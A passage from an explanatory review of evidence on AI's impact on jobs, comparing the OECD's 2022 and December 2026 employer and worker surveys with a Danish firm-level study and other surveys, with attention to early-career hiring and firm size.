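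Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, want the EU to publish live dashboards instead of infrequent reports. At a workshop in Brussels, participants chose four things to watch:

- vacancies for junior staff
- exposure to AI and its adoption in each occupation
- changes that AI causes in the structure of firms
- the share of national income that goes to labour

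Goodger and Wierzbicka also want researchers to have access to AI companies' usage data so they can check what people say about their own use of AI. They accept that overall employment figures show little immediate displacement, but worry that the EU would find out too late if this changed.

Broecke had conceded much of this in his 2023 chapter, where he wrote that research on AI was "constantly running after the facts" and called for better data. The two readings are compatible, since AI may have removed few jobs by early 2022 and many more since. The 2022 surveys are good evidence of AI's effect on jobs up to that point, but they provide almost no evidence of what has happened since.

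Few written sources show how Broecke's own view has changed since. In June 2026 he gave a recorded interview to Burkard Göpfert, a partner in a German law firm. Göpfert (2026) describes the picture as still emerging and not black and white in the written introduction to *How is AI impacting work and what might happen next?*. This is consistent with what Broecke wrote in 2023 but doesn't show whether he now expects more job losses.

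### The 2026 surveys

The second round addresses some of the criticism. According to the OECD, it covers more than 8,000 employers and more than 22,000 workers, about four times as many as the first, and extends beyond manufacturing and finance. It also took place when generative AI was widely used.

The OECD published a brief on the employment results on 1 December 2026. The summary of the OECD's *The employment impact of AI* gives the number of countries as 14, but 13 is the safer figure because the OECD's page on the surveys lists 13 by name: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Belgium and Poland the OECD surveyed only workers, so the employers' answers come from 11 countries. Broecke is responsible for research projects on AI and jobs, but that does not establish that he wrote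 the brief.

The brief's main finding is that AI is not displacing workers on a wide scale. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported the figures in *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026). Over the previous year, 39% of employers using AI had increased their staff and 11% had reduced it, compared with 12% of other employers that had reduced theirs. Few firms said AI had played a major part in the staff cuts.

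These figures do not show that AI has become less of a threat since 2022, when about a quarter of the firms using it said it had reduced employment. The 2022 question was about AI's effect on employment at the firm, while the 11% covers reductions over one year for any reason. In 2026, 8% of workers knew of AI-related job cuts at their employer, but the 15–20% in the earlier survey were from firms that used AI. Only five countries took part in both rounds, and the OECD changed the questionnaires in between. A proper comparison would need the same questions, sectors and countries.

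The results for early-career workers are more worrying. Among firms that linked staff reductions to AI, 47% said the reductions had affected early-career staff more than experienced staff. About 69% of these firms had paused hiring and 59% had dismissed people, including 31% that had done both. Hiring freezes mostly hurt people looking for jobs, many of whom are young.

These firms are a small minority, however, and young people's difficulties have other causes too. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (August 2026) noted that the gap in unemployment between young people and other workers had been widening since before large language models arrived. It found no evidence that AI was responsible. The December results don't contradict this, because AI could be reducing junior hiring at a few firms without explaining the trend in whole countries.

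The brief also found that AI appeared to pose a larger risk to low-skilled workers and employees of large firms. Danish research suggests the opposite about firm size. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combined an official survey of firms' technology with monthly records of every wage payment. They identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier path. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen behind its earlier path by 11% more than at other firms. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff.

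The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. A firm with thousands of employees is more likely than a firm with twenty to have cut at least some jobs because of AI, even if it has cut a smaller share of its jobs. Denmark was also not one of the 13 countries. But the Danish method is better suited to measuring an effect, since it doesn't depend on managers knowing why their staff numbers changed.

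It also reveals a weakness in the OECD's most reassuring figure, that 39% of AI-using employers increased their staff. In the Danish data, firms adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than by dismissing staff. A firm that takes on five people with AI, when it would have taken on ten without it, has still grown and would be counted in the 39%. The OECD's comparison between firms with and without AI does not solve this, because firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt AI.

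Bonin and colleagues agree with the OECD about the economy as a whole, finding effects too small to show up in total employment. Their study also weakens the argument that administrative records can simply replace surveys, because they needed a survey to find out which firms used AI and published only in September 2026, less than three months before the OECD's brief. Records that governments update every month can give earlier warning only if someone analyses them regularly.

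Employers and workers differ in how they expect AI to affect jobs. In the OECD survey, 71% of employers using AI expected it to make no difference to their staff numbers over the coming year, but 16% of workers seriously feared losing their job to it in that time. Young people and those without secondary education were more likely to have this fear. Employers are less optimistic over a longer period. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment over the past three years, but the executives on average expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Employees expected a rise of 0.5% at their own firms.
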